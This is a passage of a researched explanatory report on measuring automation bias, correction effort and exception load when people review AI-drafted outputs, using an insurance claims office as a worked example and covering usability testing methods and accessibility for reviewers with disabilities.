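# Measuring automation bias, correction effort and exception load in human review of AI outputs

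## What human review of AI outputs is meant to do

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system produces, such as a draft letter or a decision on an insurance claim, before it takes effect. This reviewer may accept the output, change it, reject it or escalate it to a colleague. The organisation counts the check as a safeguard because it expects the AI system to be wrong sometimes and people to notice when it is. *Overreliance on AI*, a literature review for Microsoft (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), describes users in this position as the last line of defence against AI failures. The check can fail unnoticed, since a wrong output that a reviewer has accepted looks the same in the files as a right one.

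Some organisations have a person review every output. The insurer Allianz does this in Australia with small claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. Seven AI programs, called agents, each carry out one step, such as checking the customer's cover, the weather on the day or signs of fraud. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025), the last agent writes a summary and a claims professional then decides on payment.

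Other processes send people only the exceptions, which are the items the automated path cannot finish. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026) reports that 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025 went through with no human step, and that cases on which the system was uncertain went to human experts. Reviewers of exceptions can give each case more time, but they never see the wrong outputs that the system did not flag, which go straight to the customer.

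The two arrangements can be hard to tell apart. In its 2026 account of the Australian food claims, Allianz mentions that potential rejections go to experienced handlers, which sounds closer to exception review, but it does not say that approvals now go out unseen. Practice also varies across firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, a survey published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said that employees review all of its content before use, and a similar share said that employees check a fifth of it or less. These figures are respondents' own reports of how much employees review, and they do not measure how many mistakes the reviews catch.

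### Terms, with everyday cases

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough, even when contrary evidence is available. An example is a driver who stops reading road signs because the satnav is usually right.

Researchers can't count a tendency directly, so they count what people do. Over-reliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, for example when someone taps a suggested email reply that agrees to meet on the wrong day. Under-reliance is rejecting or changing an output that is right, for example when a driver distrusts a good detour suggested by the satnav and stays in the traffic jam. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) trace a separate literature on under-reliance from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on the "disuse" of automation to later work on algorithm aversion, in which people who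 have seen an algorithm make a mistake discount its advice even where it outperforms them.

A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, such as following a satnav past a no-entry sign and the wrong way down a one-way street. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, someone sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. Exception-only review comes close to building omission errors into the process, because nobody reviews the outputs that the system does not flag.

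Three rates measure this behaviour. Suppose a program transcribes a meeting in 200 lines and gets 10 of them wrong. The error rate before review, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong when they reach the reviewer, here 10 in 200, or 5%. A secretary reads the transcript and spots 7 of the 10, so the catch rate, *h*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer identifies as wrong, is 70%. She also "corrects" 19 of the 190 lines that were right, so the false-correction rate, *f*, is 10%. The denominators are easy to mix up because *e* is a share of all outputs, *h* of the wrong ones only, and *f* of the right ones only.

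### From cockpits to AI tools

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, detecting faults and recommending responses, and Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied what happens when such aids are wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist told them to, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. The term was in use by 1996, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, and they were already interested in other fields, including nuclear power.

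Later writers still quote the definition of automation bias from a 1998 study of airline cockpits. In that study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for the omission and commission errors that come from treating automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). They defined the bias as the errors themselves, whereas most current usage, including the definition given above, refers to the tendency behind them.

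People also miss things without a computer's help, so Skitka compared the two conditions in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this work. She gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flight task, half of them with an automated monitoring aid. Of six events that the aid did not announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students who had never had one missed 0.18. The participants were not pilots, but the gap is hard to attribute to ordinary inattention. The aided group also did better over all 100 events, so the result is not an argument for removing the aid.

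Researchers had mostly studied automation bias separately from complacency, the tendency to monitor a usually reliable machine less closely. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of both and proposed a single explanation based on attention. They found that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In their account, automation bias, which had seemed to be a fault of judgement, overlaps with complacency because the operator gives too little attention to information that would show the machine's advice to be wrong.

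According to the work that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, automation bias grows when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis, and when users aren't told how confident the system is in each case. Workload, time limits and who is accountable for the result also affect the bias. A finished draft decision is about as specific as a recommendation can be, so on this account AI drafting carries a higher risk of automation bias.

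A later review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in single-task work as well, including the reading of medical images, so reviewers can show it even when no other task divides their attention. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025 in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025). They cite Lyell and Coiera's review for the point that undue trust becomes more likely as the output gets harder to verify. They also note that researchers still disagree over whether complacency and automation bias are separate, and they treat the two as one for simplicity.

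Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting readily available evidence, as when a claims reviewer never opens the policy. In the strong form, the person sees the evidence and follows the system anyway, as when a reviewer reads the policy's exclusion and still approves the payment. A reminder to open the policy will do little to help the second reviewer. Both reviewers accept a wrong output, so the catch rate alone cannot distinguish the two forms.

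The same authors argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. That seems right for assigning blame, but the customer still gets the wrong decision. This is one reason to measure over-reliance as behaviour and look for its cause separately.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including those used in medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links the bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), names automation bias as something human overseers should remain aware of.

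### An insurer's office

A worked example makes the quantities easier to follow. The office and its numbers are invented, but the set-up resembles real tools such as Insurance Copilot. That tool gives recommendations to claims handlers at Allianz, who verify the information and make the final decision.

The office receives 2,000 AI-drafted claim decisions a day. Of these, 100 (5%) are wrong. Some approve a claim that the policy excludes, and others refuse one that it covers or get the sum wrong. Nobody in the office knows which ones are wrong, and the office has 30 staff hours a day for review.

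If reviewers look at every draft, 30 hours over 2,000 drafts gives them 54 seconds each, which is enough to read a short draft but perhaps not to check it against the policy. If they look only at exceptions, and the system passes them 200 drafts, they have nine minutes for each, but any wrong draft among the other 1,800 goes to a customer without review.

What matters to the customers is the residual error rate, the share of outputs still wrong after review. It has two parts, the wrong outputs that reviewers miss and the right ones that they spoil. If every output gets a review, and every error that a reviewer spots also gets the right correction, then

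residual error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the reviewers catch 70 of the 100 wrong drafts and spoil 19 of the 1,900 right ones (*h* = 70%, *f* = 1%). Then 30 + 19 = 49 wrong decisions go out, or 2.45%, so review has roughly halved the errors. The second term, which counts the errors reviewers introduce, tends to get too little attention. Because right drafts outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, a false-correction rate of only about 5.3% would create 100 new errors a day, as many as the AI system made.

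Many offices would find it easier to measure the override rate, which is the share of all outputs that reviewers change or reject, rightly or wrongly. It equals *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*. In the case just given, reviewers override 70 + 19 = 89 drafts. A worse team that catches 30 wrong drafts and spoils 59 right ones also overrides 89, but it sends out 129 wrong decisions (70 missed and 59 spoiled), more than if nobody had reviewed anything. A manager with only the override count could not tell the two teams apart.

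A process is controlled if the organisation knows its residual error rate, the rate stays within a stated limit, and someone monitors it and will act if it changes. A low error rate is not enough, because an office might send out very few wrong decisions while its AI system happens to be performing well, yet have no way of noticing when that changes.

There are five views on what best shows that a process is controlled. Some people favour observing real users doing real tasks, since reviewers may check quite differently in a demonstration than at their own desks with a queue waiting. Others start with access, because a check is no safeguard on days when the assigned reviewer cannot use the screen it depends on. A third group favours testing what share of known errors reviewers catch. A known error is a wrong output whose correct answer the evaluator has, either because the evaluator planted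 it or because someone found it earlier in real work. A fourth group would record correction effort, which is the time, edits and mental work needed to check an output and make it usable, because a reviewer who approved an output in four seconds can hardly have opened the policy. The fifth group looks at exception load, which is the staff time that exceptions demand compared with the staff time available, because they expect even skilled reviewers to start letting errors through once demand exceeds capacity.

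## Observing representative users at work

Human-factors engineers, who study how people use equipment, hold that a measure of human review is valid only if the people who will do the reviewing complete the real task on the real screens, with the usual time limit and interruptions. In the insurer's office, that means observing claims handlers who have 54 seconds for each draft and a phone that keeps ringing. A manager who tries the tool on a quiet afternoon, with ten minutes for each draft, may spot nearly every error, but nobody in the office works under those conditions.

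Small details of a test's set-up can affect its results. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check suggested carbon dioxide figures against tables from company reports. When participants had to supply a correction for each figure they flagged as wrong, they accepted more incorrect figures. If an office's reviewers must rewrite faulty letters in their daily work, a test in which they only click "wrong" might therefore overstate how many errors they catch.

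### Standards and guidance

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of a product. ISO confirmed this edition in 2023, and it remains current.

Usability in this sense has three parts. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goals. Efficiency is the time, effort or money they use relative to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. In the office example, where review cut the wrong decisions from 100 to 49 a day, effectiveness is the share of decisions that are right after review, 97.55%. Efficiency could be the staff time per error removed, which is 30 hours divided by a net 51 errors, or about 35 minutes. Satisfaction is weak evidence of control, because a reviewer who trusts the tool too much may be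 happy with it.

ISO defines effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in relation to specified users, goals and context of use, which includes the tasks, the resources and the technical, physical and organisational surroundings. A vendor therefore can't supply a catch rate with the software, and a rate measured at another firm, with different handlers and deadlines, is evidence about that firm.

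The standard also covers use errors, which are things a user does or fails to do that lead to a different result from the one the maker intended or the user expected. The user may never notice the error. Approving a wrong draft is a use error. ISO prefers this term to "user error" because it does not imply that the user is to blame, so it suits a study whose participants have to talk frankly about what they missed.

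ISO does not prescribe a method of evaluation, but an office can borrow one from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to judge whether nurses and patients can use devices such as infusion pumps safely. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) is the current version of guidance that the agency first issued in 2016. According to Research Collective, a consultancy, the August 2026 revision updated the definitions, changed the section on documentation and dropped a template for reports. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's expectations for testing as unchanged.

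The FDA guidance is not binding, even on device makers, and does not cover office software, but most of its reasoning applies there too. In the 2016 wording, FDA sets four conditions for validation testing, the final test of a design: the participants represent the actual users, they perform all the critical tasks, the interface is the final one, and the test is realistic enough to represent actual use.

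### Setting up a study

An evaluator begins by listing the user groups and their tasks. A user group is a set of users who differ from the others in ways that could affect the result. The office might separate its permanent claims handlers, the senior staff who take escalations and the temporary staff who join after a storm. FDA's July 2026 briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, recommended an analysis that includes every user task and identifies the critical ones. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm, so even a rare task can be critical. In the office, checking a draft refusal against the policy is probably critical, but correcting the greeting in a letter is not.

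Participants should match the real staff in role, experience and language, and should include people with disabilities if the staff does. For devices on the US market, the FDA wants participants who live in the United States, because clinical practice, units of measurement and language differ elsewhere. Similarly, an office whose handlers read drafts in their second language should recruit participants who do the same. The FDA also tells manufacturers not to test on their own employees, except in rare cases where all the users work for the manufacturer. An insurer's reviewers nearly always work for the insurer, so it can test on its own employees but should leave out those who built, bought or championed the tool.

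The recruitment form should also ask about attitudes to AI. Beck and colleagues found that attitude predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Sceptical participants detected errors more reliably, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. Staff who volunteer for an AI pilot are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, so a study of volunteers could overstate over-reliance across the office, and a study of sceptics could understate it. The researchers asked six questions about attitudes a week before the task, in what looked like an unrelated survey, so that the questions would be less likely to influence the work. They did not assign attitudes at random, and their participants were crowdworkers rather than claims professionals, so the size of the gap may not carry over, but the questions take little time to ask.

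The cases should come from real work, but observing live work alone is not enough. An observer who sits beside a handler for 90 minutes sees about 100 drafts, of which about five are wrong, and neither of them knows which five. Evaluators can instead take past claims whose correct outcome the office has since established, store the AI's draft for each, and show every participant the same drafts, including some with known errors. Beck and colleagues controlled their material in a similar way in a Wizard of Oz study, where the experimenters secretly play the part of the machine.

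Before the test, the evaluator defines what counts as success on each task. The evaluator should also vary the order of the cases between participants, because researchers have found that people rely on a system more when they see its strengths before its weaknesses.

The drafts should also come from the version of the AI system that the office will use. The FDA's approach suits AI review less well here because it concentrates on the user interface. Staff at the FDA briefing gave the example of software that detects gastrointestinal lesions. If its maker improves the detection algorithm without changing what the user sees or does, the application for approval needs only a conclusion and a short summary on human factors. The staff stressed that this concerns the paperwork, not how much testing the maker should do. But a new model behind the same screen can make different or rarer mistakes,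 which a reviewer's old habits may not catch.

The FDA wants tests to include any surroundings that might affect use, such as dim lighting, distractions and multitasking. In a claims office, the equivalents are a visible queue, incoming calls and the normal time limit. Participants get the same training that staff would get, then wait between an hour and several days before the test, because people forget. Manuals stay within reach, but nobody tells participants to open them. Most validation tests simulate use in this way, but the FDA recommends a further test in actual use where a simulation can't reproduce the setting. A claims office could likewise test staff on stored cases and then observe them at their desks.

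### Comparing work with and without the AI

Participants should also handle some claims without AI drafts to provide a baseline. As in Skitka's flight task, errors made with the aid are hard to interpret without one. Handlers working without a draft have no draft errors to catch, so the comparison uses the share of final decisions that are wrong and the time those decisions took.

Participants' impressions can't replace the baseline. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 software developers through 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, in projects they knew well. The developers expected AI tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. They misjudged the overall effect even though they had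 reported the time for each task themselves. Tools have improved since early 2025 and the slowdown may well have gone, but the result is a reason not to rely only on asking people whether AI helps them.

The developers first listed their tasks. For nearly all of these tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. The order matters because people who know the condition in advance may pick tasks that suit it.

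Random assignment also corrects for the effect of practice. Suppose AI drafts save 30 seconds a claim, and practice saves 20 seconds a claim in whichever session comes second. If everyone works without AI first, the AI session looks 50 seconds a claim faster. In a crossover design, half of the participants, chosen at random, start with AI and the other half without, and then they swap. The group that starts with AI saves only 10 seconds, because practice now speeds up the session without AI, and the average of 50 and 10 is the true 30. Judging a claim once affects how a person judges it again, so the evaluator needs two sets of claims of similar difficulty and has to rotate them between the sessions with and without AI.

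A crossover gives unreliable results if one way of working affects the next. A handler who has spent the morning approving drafts may be out of the habit of reading policies by the afternoon, and swapping the order does not reliably cancel that effect. Evaluators can leave a few days between sessions, or give each participant only one condition, as Beck and colleagues did when they divided participants among eight versions of the task. The second option needs many more people because participants no longer serve as their own comparison.

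### Observing, recording and asking

The observer does not help during the session, because FDA wants participants to work as independently and naturally as possible. Even a badly timed nod could invalidate a case. If handlers can normally phone a senior colleague, they may do so in the test, but the colleague stays out of the room and does not guide them through the task. The observer notes outcomes, errors, repeated attempts, visible confusion and close calls, which is FDA's term for near misses in which the user recovers before any harm results. For example, a handler might click "approve", then stop and reopen the claim.

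The agency excludes timing from validation tests unless the evaluator has defined a task as time-critical in advance. In AI review the time limit is part of the job, so there is a good case for defining review tasks this way.

A silent observer sees things that no software records, such as a glance at a paper file or a question to a neighbour, but the observer's presence may make people more careful. Having participants think aloud as they work reveals their reasons at the moment of decision, but takes more time than a 54-second limit allows. Worse, reviewers who have to explain why a draft looks right may check it, a step they would otherwise have skipped because of automation bias. FDA accepts thinking aloud while a design is still changing but rules it out for validation, because it does not reflect actual use.

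Screen recording interferes less with the work. It shows which documents a reviewer opened and in what order, though not whether the reviewer read them. Analysis is slow. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of recordings, 29% of the developers' working time in the study, by hand at a resolution of about ten seconds. Recordings of a claims screen also contain customers' data, so the office has to settle consent and storage before recording starts.

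Logs that the system already keeps disturb reviewers least and can cover all of them for months. They are harder to interpret, since a long gap might be careful reading or a coffee break. If staff learn that managers judge them on the logs, some will open the policy just to have it recorded. For testing how people really review, the best combination seems to be a recording with a silent observer at some distance, using logs as a check. Thinking aloud seems better kept for earlier design work.

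The interview comes after all the cases, so that a question about one error does not put the participant on guard for the next. FDA recommends neutral, open questions, first about the product as a whole and then about what happened in each error and near miss, and how. A short workload questionnaire can follow. Some participants will not have noticed an error or can't explain it, but when they can, their answer helps to distinguish errors that look identical in the results. For example, the recording shows whether a reviewer who approved a wrong payment opened the policy. If the reviewer did open it, the interview may reveal whether they overlooked the exclusion or saw it but trusted the draft anyway, which is the strong form of automation bias.

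The agency gives a comparable example from blood glucose testing, in which participants skipped the disinfectant wipe even though they had read the warning and knew the risk of infection. Their reason was "that's just not how I do it". The agency judges that a redesign would be unlikely to change this behavior.

Other answers suggest faults in the test. In another of the agency's examples, a participant did not check an expiry date because they thought the test was unlikely to include expired components. A reviewer who assumes that the evaluator will supply only good drafts makes the same kind of mistake. FDA calls these errors test artifacts and warns that a large number of them may mean the test conditions affected behaviour too much.

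### How being watched changes the work

People may work differently when they know someone is watching, which is often called the Hawthorne effect. The FDA cautions that test participants can be unrealistically careful, and that people in clinical studies work under closer supervision than ordinary users do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links automation bias to accountability, and an observer is someone to answer to, so automation bias may be especially sensitive to being watched. A catch rate from an observed session is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

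A randomised comparison only partly corrects for the extra care people take when they are observed. If observation makes people more careful by the same amount with and without AI, its effect cancels out when the two error rates are compared, though each rate will still be too low. But observation may well have a larger effect in the AI session, where people could otherwise accept a finished draft without checking it. In that case the study will understate how much the AI misleads people.

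Observers can visit for a few days before collecting data, so that staff get used to them, and can sit out of the reviewer's sight. They can then use logs to check whether reviewers are working at their usual pace. If reviewers spend 54 seconds on a draft in an ordinary week but 80 during the study, the study has measured slower reviews than customers normally get.

### How many participants

For validation, FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the probability that at least one of *n* participants encounters it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a problem that affects 10% of users, this probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, with 15 participants. It is 41% with five participants, and reaching 95% takes 29. If the problem affects only 1% of users, the probability with 15 participants is 14%.

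The agency's number is based on an experiment that Faulkner published in 2003, in which 60 people used the same software. Samples of 15 users found 97% of the known problems on average, and 90% at worst. Samples of five averaged 86%, but the worst found only 55%. Both averages are higher than the 79% above, presumably because many of the problems affected far more than a tenth of users. For early tests, when designers are mainly looking for common problems, the standards document IEC 62366-2 suggests five to eight participants, according to Outsourced Pharma (2019).

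FDA points out that such formulas assume every user is equally likely to encounter a problem, which is not true in practice. Suppose the affected 10% are half of the night shift, which makes up a fifth of the staff and uses an older screen. Testing 15 people from the night shift will almost certainly reveal the problem, but testing people from the day shift never will, however many take part. The minimum therefore applies to each group separately.

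Observing a problem once is enough to establish that it exists, and a few interviews may explain it. In a hypothetical case from FDA, three participants begin to purge an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. Two others make no error but find the same screen confusing, and all five suggest ways to make it clearer. The designers can fix the screen without knowing how common the error is. FDA describes validation testing as mainly qualitative and does not intend it to measure how often an error occurs. Slides from the National Academies contrast this with FDA's criteria for sterility and drug stability, which rest on inferential statistics.

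Fifteen people are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely. Suppose each of 15 handlers sees one draft that ignores a policy exclusion, and 12 of them catch it. The observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, runs from about 52% to 96%. With 100 wrong drafts a day, handlers could miss anywhere from about four to 48. Even if all 15 handlers catch the error, the true miss rate could be 18%, since a rate that high would still produce a perfect score about one time in 20. Showing each handler more known errors would narrow the range, but spreading those extra errors across new handlers would narrow it more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the evaluator picked the errors because they are dangerous rather than typical, even 1,500 handlers would not yield the catch rate for an ordinary day's drafts.

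## Measuring accessibility for reviewers with disabilities

Suppose the insurer's office has 20 reviewers who each check 100 drafts a day, and one of them is blind. She uses a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud or sends the text to a braille display, but the policies are scanned images with no text it can read. Her colleagues catch 70 of their 95 wrong drafts, but she catches none of her five because the errors show only when a draft is compared with the policy. The office's catch rate is 70%, the same as if every reviewer caught seven in ten, even though the claims she reviews get no real check.

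Accessibility researchers hold that a review step does not safeguard the items handled by reviewers with disabilities who cannot perform it, and that an average over all users hides this. They blame the tool. The usual definition of automation bias supports them, because it requires contrary evidence to be available to the reviewer. These reviewers cannot access that evidence, so telling them to be more vigilant would not help.

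### Why checking can be harder than accepting

A screen-reader user may be able to approve an AI draft without being able to check it. An "approve" button is easy to make accessible because it needs just a text label and a way to press it from the keyboard, but the evidence is harder. The source may be a scan, the AI's changes may appear only as yellow highlighting, and the system's confidence may be a colour with no text equivalent.

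*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites disabled scholars who studied their own use of AI and found that the source, the output or the means of checking it was often inaccessible. *Position: Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how developers train and test AI agents. They typically assume that users can verify intermediate results and recover easily from mistakes, which often isn't true for blind users.

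Cha, Jackson and colleagues interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025 for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025). Some described chatbots with unlabelled buttons and no headings, so they had to listen to their own question again before reaching the answer. A coding assistant beeped at every suggestion and then interrupted the screen reader to announce it. Updates sometimes broke features that had worked. Many had turned to AI partly to stop asking colleagues for help, but checking for AI errors took many steps with a screen reader, and for technical diagrams it could be impossible without a sighted colleague.

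These are self-reports, with no sighted group for comparison. The participants also valued the tools, so taking AI away from disabled reviewers would be a poor remedy. One participant had spent whole days searching code character by character for errors that a chatbot could now find at once.

A reviewer with low vision who magnifies the screen four times sees about a sixteenth of it at once, so she can't read a draft and a policy side by side as others do and has to remember the wording of one while she finds the other. Reviewers with motor disabilities may work by keyboard, voice or a single switch, so every extra step takes them more time and effort. If approving takes one command and opening the policy takes twelve, the design makes approving a draft easier than checking it.

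Deaf reviewers can't use evidence that exists only as sound, such as a recorded phone call without a transcript. Reviewers with dyslexia, or with memory or attention difficulties, may be unable to use on-screen evidence that is dense, spread over several tabs and must be read against a countdown. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that meaningful oversight depends on accessible interfaces in plain language. Research on how disabled people check AI output has concentrated on blind and low-vision users, so the examples for other groups are based on how people use the equipment, not on measured catch rates.

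### What a technical standard catches

Many organisations measure accessibility by checking conformity with a technical standard. The best known is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium. It consists of testable statements, called success criteria, at levels A, AA and AAA. A page conforms at AA if it meets every A and AA criterion. The European standard EN 301 549 adopts WCAG criteria and adds requirements for other technology, including desktop software and hardware.

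The case for this approach is strong because a buyer can write a standard into a contract, check that a tool meets it before any reviewer starts work, and compare vendors on equal terms. A standard also protects future reviewers with disabilities that no current reviewer has. Several WCAG criteria apply directly to review. Colour must not be the only way of conveying information, which rules out showing confidence by colour alone, and users must be able to turn off, adjust or extend most time limits.

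Power, Freire and colleagues (2012), in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, tested how many of the problems blind people met on websites were covered by WCAG 2.0, then the current version of the guidelines. They had 32 blind people try 16 websites, with ten participants on each site. Participants thought aloud while doing tasks such as booking concert tickets, and rated each problem as they met it. WCAG 2.0 covered 50.4% of the 1,383 problems they met.

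Most of the covered problems arose where the site had not followed the relevant criterion, so better conformity might have prevented them. But 16.7% arose on pages that had followed it. Ten users still had 51 problems on the one site whose home page met level AAA, and they rated six of those problems catastrophic.

Sites that conformed did not have significantly fewer problems than the others, but so few conformed that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Users did meet more problems on sites that broke more criteria. WCAG has since been updated to versions 2.1 and 2.2, so the 50.4% figure may not hold today.

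The gaps matter for review because many involved trouble finding content. In 13.5% of all problems, users either failed to find content where they expected it or found it somewhere unexpected. Other users had to go through too many steps to reach it. A claims screen could pass an audit even if reviewers had to go through four menus to get from the draft to the policy exclusions.

Power and colleagues argue that accessibility has to include everything that stops disabled people from using a page, including usability problems that sighted people also meet. They cite earlier research in which blind users rated shared problems as more severe than sighted users did. Their argument is convincing for a review step, since a menu that takes a sighted reviewer five seconds may take a screen-reader user the whole time limit. Garaventa (2012), responding to the study on a web accessibility mailing list,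 pointed out that users' experience with their assistive technology also matters. An evaluator should record that experience, but an office still has to provide a check that its actual reviewers can perform.

Auditors also make mistakes. Power and colleagues cite a test in which expert evaluators using WCAG 2.0 missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false. *ScreenAudit* (2025) describes an AI-based checker that found 69.2% of the screen-reader errors in a set of mobile apps, so automation does not yet remove the need for human testing.

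An audit can find an unlabelled button on a page that no test participant opens, while a test with disabled reviewers can find that a button works but the evidence is too far away to use. Requiring conformity before buying a tool makes sense, but only a test with users can show whether reviewers can check its output.

### How blind people check AI output

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind or visually impaired Twitter users go through 14 posts with machine-written image captions. Four captions were completely wrong. Although the researchers had warned them that this would happen, participants tended to explain mismatches away. One caption described a photograph of Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage as a man doing a skateboard trick, with a note that the system was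 not really confident. One participant said she only half trusted captions and normally asked her daughter before sharing a picture, but that she would probably have shared this one.

An online experiment with 100 visually impaired people then varied the wording of the warnings. When a caption fitted its post badly, stating the chance that it was wrong rather than right lowered average trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. The effect was statistically significant but small, and it concerned trust ratings, not errors caught. The warnings were in plain text that a screen reader could announce, so making the confidence signal accessible may do little if the evidence behind it remains inaccessible.

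Later systems write better descriptions, but their errors can be harder to notice. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about photographs. Over two weeks, the participants logged 551 uses. They rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5, although 22.2% of its answers to their follow-up questions were wrong. For questions about text and graphics, 34.6% of answers contained at least one made-up detail, such as a dose of 200 mg for a medicine labeled 100 mg. All the participants were experienced with such apps. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier to detect without sight.

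Blind users find ways to check AI output. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) scanned a tin's barcode, then checked the AI's description against it. Another, in *More Than Just Access* (2026), caught a wrong measurement through prior knowledge of the subject. A claims reviewer could similarly compare a draft with a policy database that works with a screen reader. But in *Say It My Way* (2026), blind participants checked AI's descriptions and its directions to objects more often than the text it read aloud. That is worrying for office work, since Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found text and graphics especially prone to error.

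Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested a way to check AI image descriptions without relying on sight. Fifteen blind and low-vision participants had up to four minutes per image to name unreliable claims. For each image, they received one AI description, a list of nine from three models, or an organised account of where the nine agreed and disagreed. Across 45 trials in each condition, they correctly identified 7 false claims with one description, 42 with the list and 63 with the organised account.

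Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so these counts are not catch rates. False alarms also rose, from five with a single description to 13 with the organised account. With one description, participants most often suspected a claim because detail was missing, which would not help them catch a draft that was detailed but wrong. With several, they relied almost entirely on inconsistencies between the descriptions. An office could give its reviewers a second model's answer for comparison, but they would still miss any error that both models made.

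An AI agent could also operate the inaccessible screen and fetch the evidence. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) collected 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave such an agent over three weeks. GPT-5, the best of the five models they tested, succeeded on 52.5%. Later models may do better, but the reviewer would still have to check the agent's work as well as the draft.

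None of these studies compared blind and sighted reviewers' catch rates on the same drafts, so an office has to measure its own.

### Measures for a review tool

Unaided completion is the share of drafts that a reviewer decides on after consulting the evidence, without another person's help. The reviewer's own assistive technology does not count as help. The evaluator has to define the task as checking the draft against the policy, because otherwise anyone who can press "approve" will score 100%. Help from a colleague may work well, but the check then depends on that colleague being available.

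Relative time compares how long disabled and other reviewers take to review the same drafts. It should include only drafts for which the reviewer reached the evidence, because otherwise an inaccessible tool will look fast. If a proper check took a screen-reader user three times as long, it would take 162 seconds instead of 54, and she could check 33 drafts in her 90 minutes a day instead of 100. The threefold difference is hypothetical, but blind participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) said that checking AI-written technical instructions meant trying each step, listening to the result and sometimes undoing it.

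Evaluators can also count the steps from the draft to the clause that settles the claim, and compare them with the steps needed to approve. They should count from a recording of someone using assistive technology, since the designer's shortest route may depend on a link that the screen reader never announces.

Catch rate by group is measured by running the known-error test separately for groups such as screen-reader users and people who use magnification. Each group should get the same errors, including some that reviewers can find in the draft alone and some that they can find only by checking the source. A reviewer who catches misspelt names but misses claims that the policy excludes probably cannot access the policy.

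Participants in the study by Power and colleagues rated the severity of barriers as cosmetic, minor, major or catastrophic. This works for barriers that people notice, but a blind reviewer may never learn that the screen shows confidence by colour. The evaluator should therefore also list every piece of evidence on the screen and record which pieces each reviewer reached. If a barrier hides evidence but leaves "approve" working, the evaluator should rate it catastrophic, even if the reviewer found the task easy.

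An office with one or two disabled reviewers cannot turn these results into useful percentages. If two screen-reader users both complete the task, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still runs from about 16% to 100%. Their needs may also differ, since one may listen to speech and the other read braille. The office can instead report each case separately, describing the person's equipment and experience, the evidence they reached, the steps, time and help they needed, and the barriers they met. Once the office has removed a barrier, the same person can try the task again.

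Such reports can easily identify someone. If an office has only one blind reviewer, a catch rate for "screen-reader users" is her score. One participant told Cha and colleagues that he had lost projects after disclosing his blindness. Taking part should therefore be voluntary, and managers should receive the list of barriers, not individual scores. Outside testers who use similar equipment can add cases, although they will know less about claims. The office should repeat the test when the software changes, since updates can break accessibility.

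### Which rules reach workplace tools

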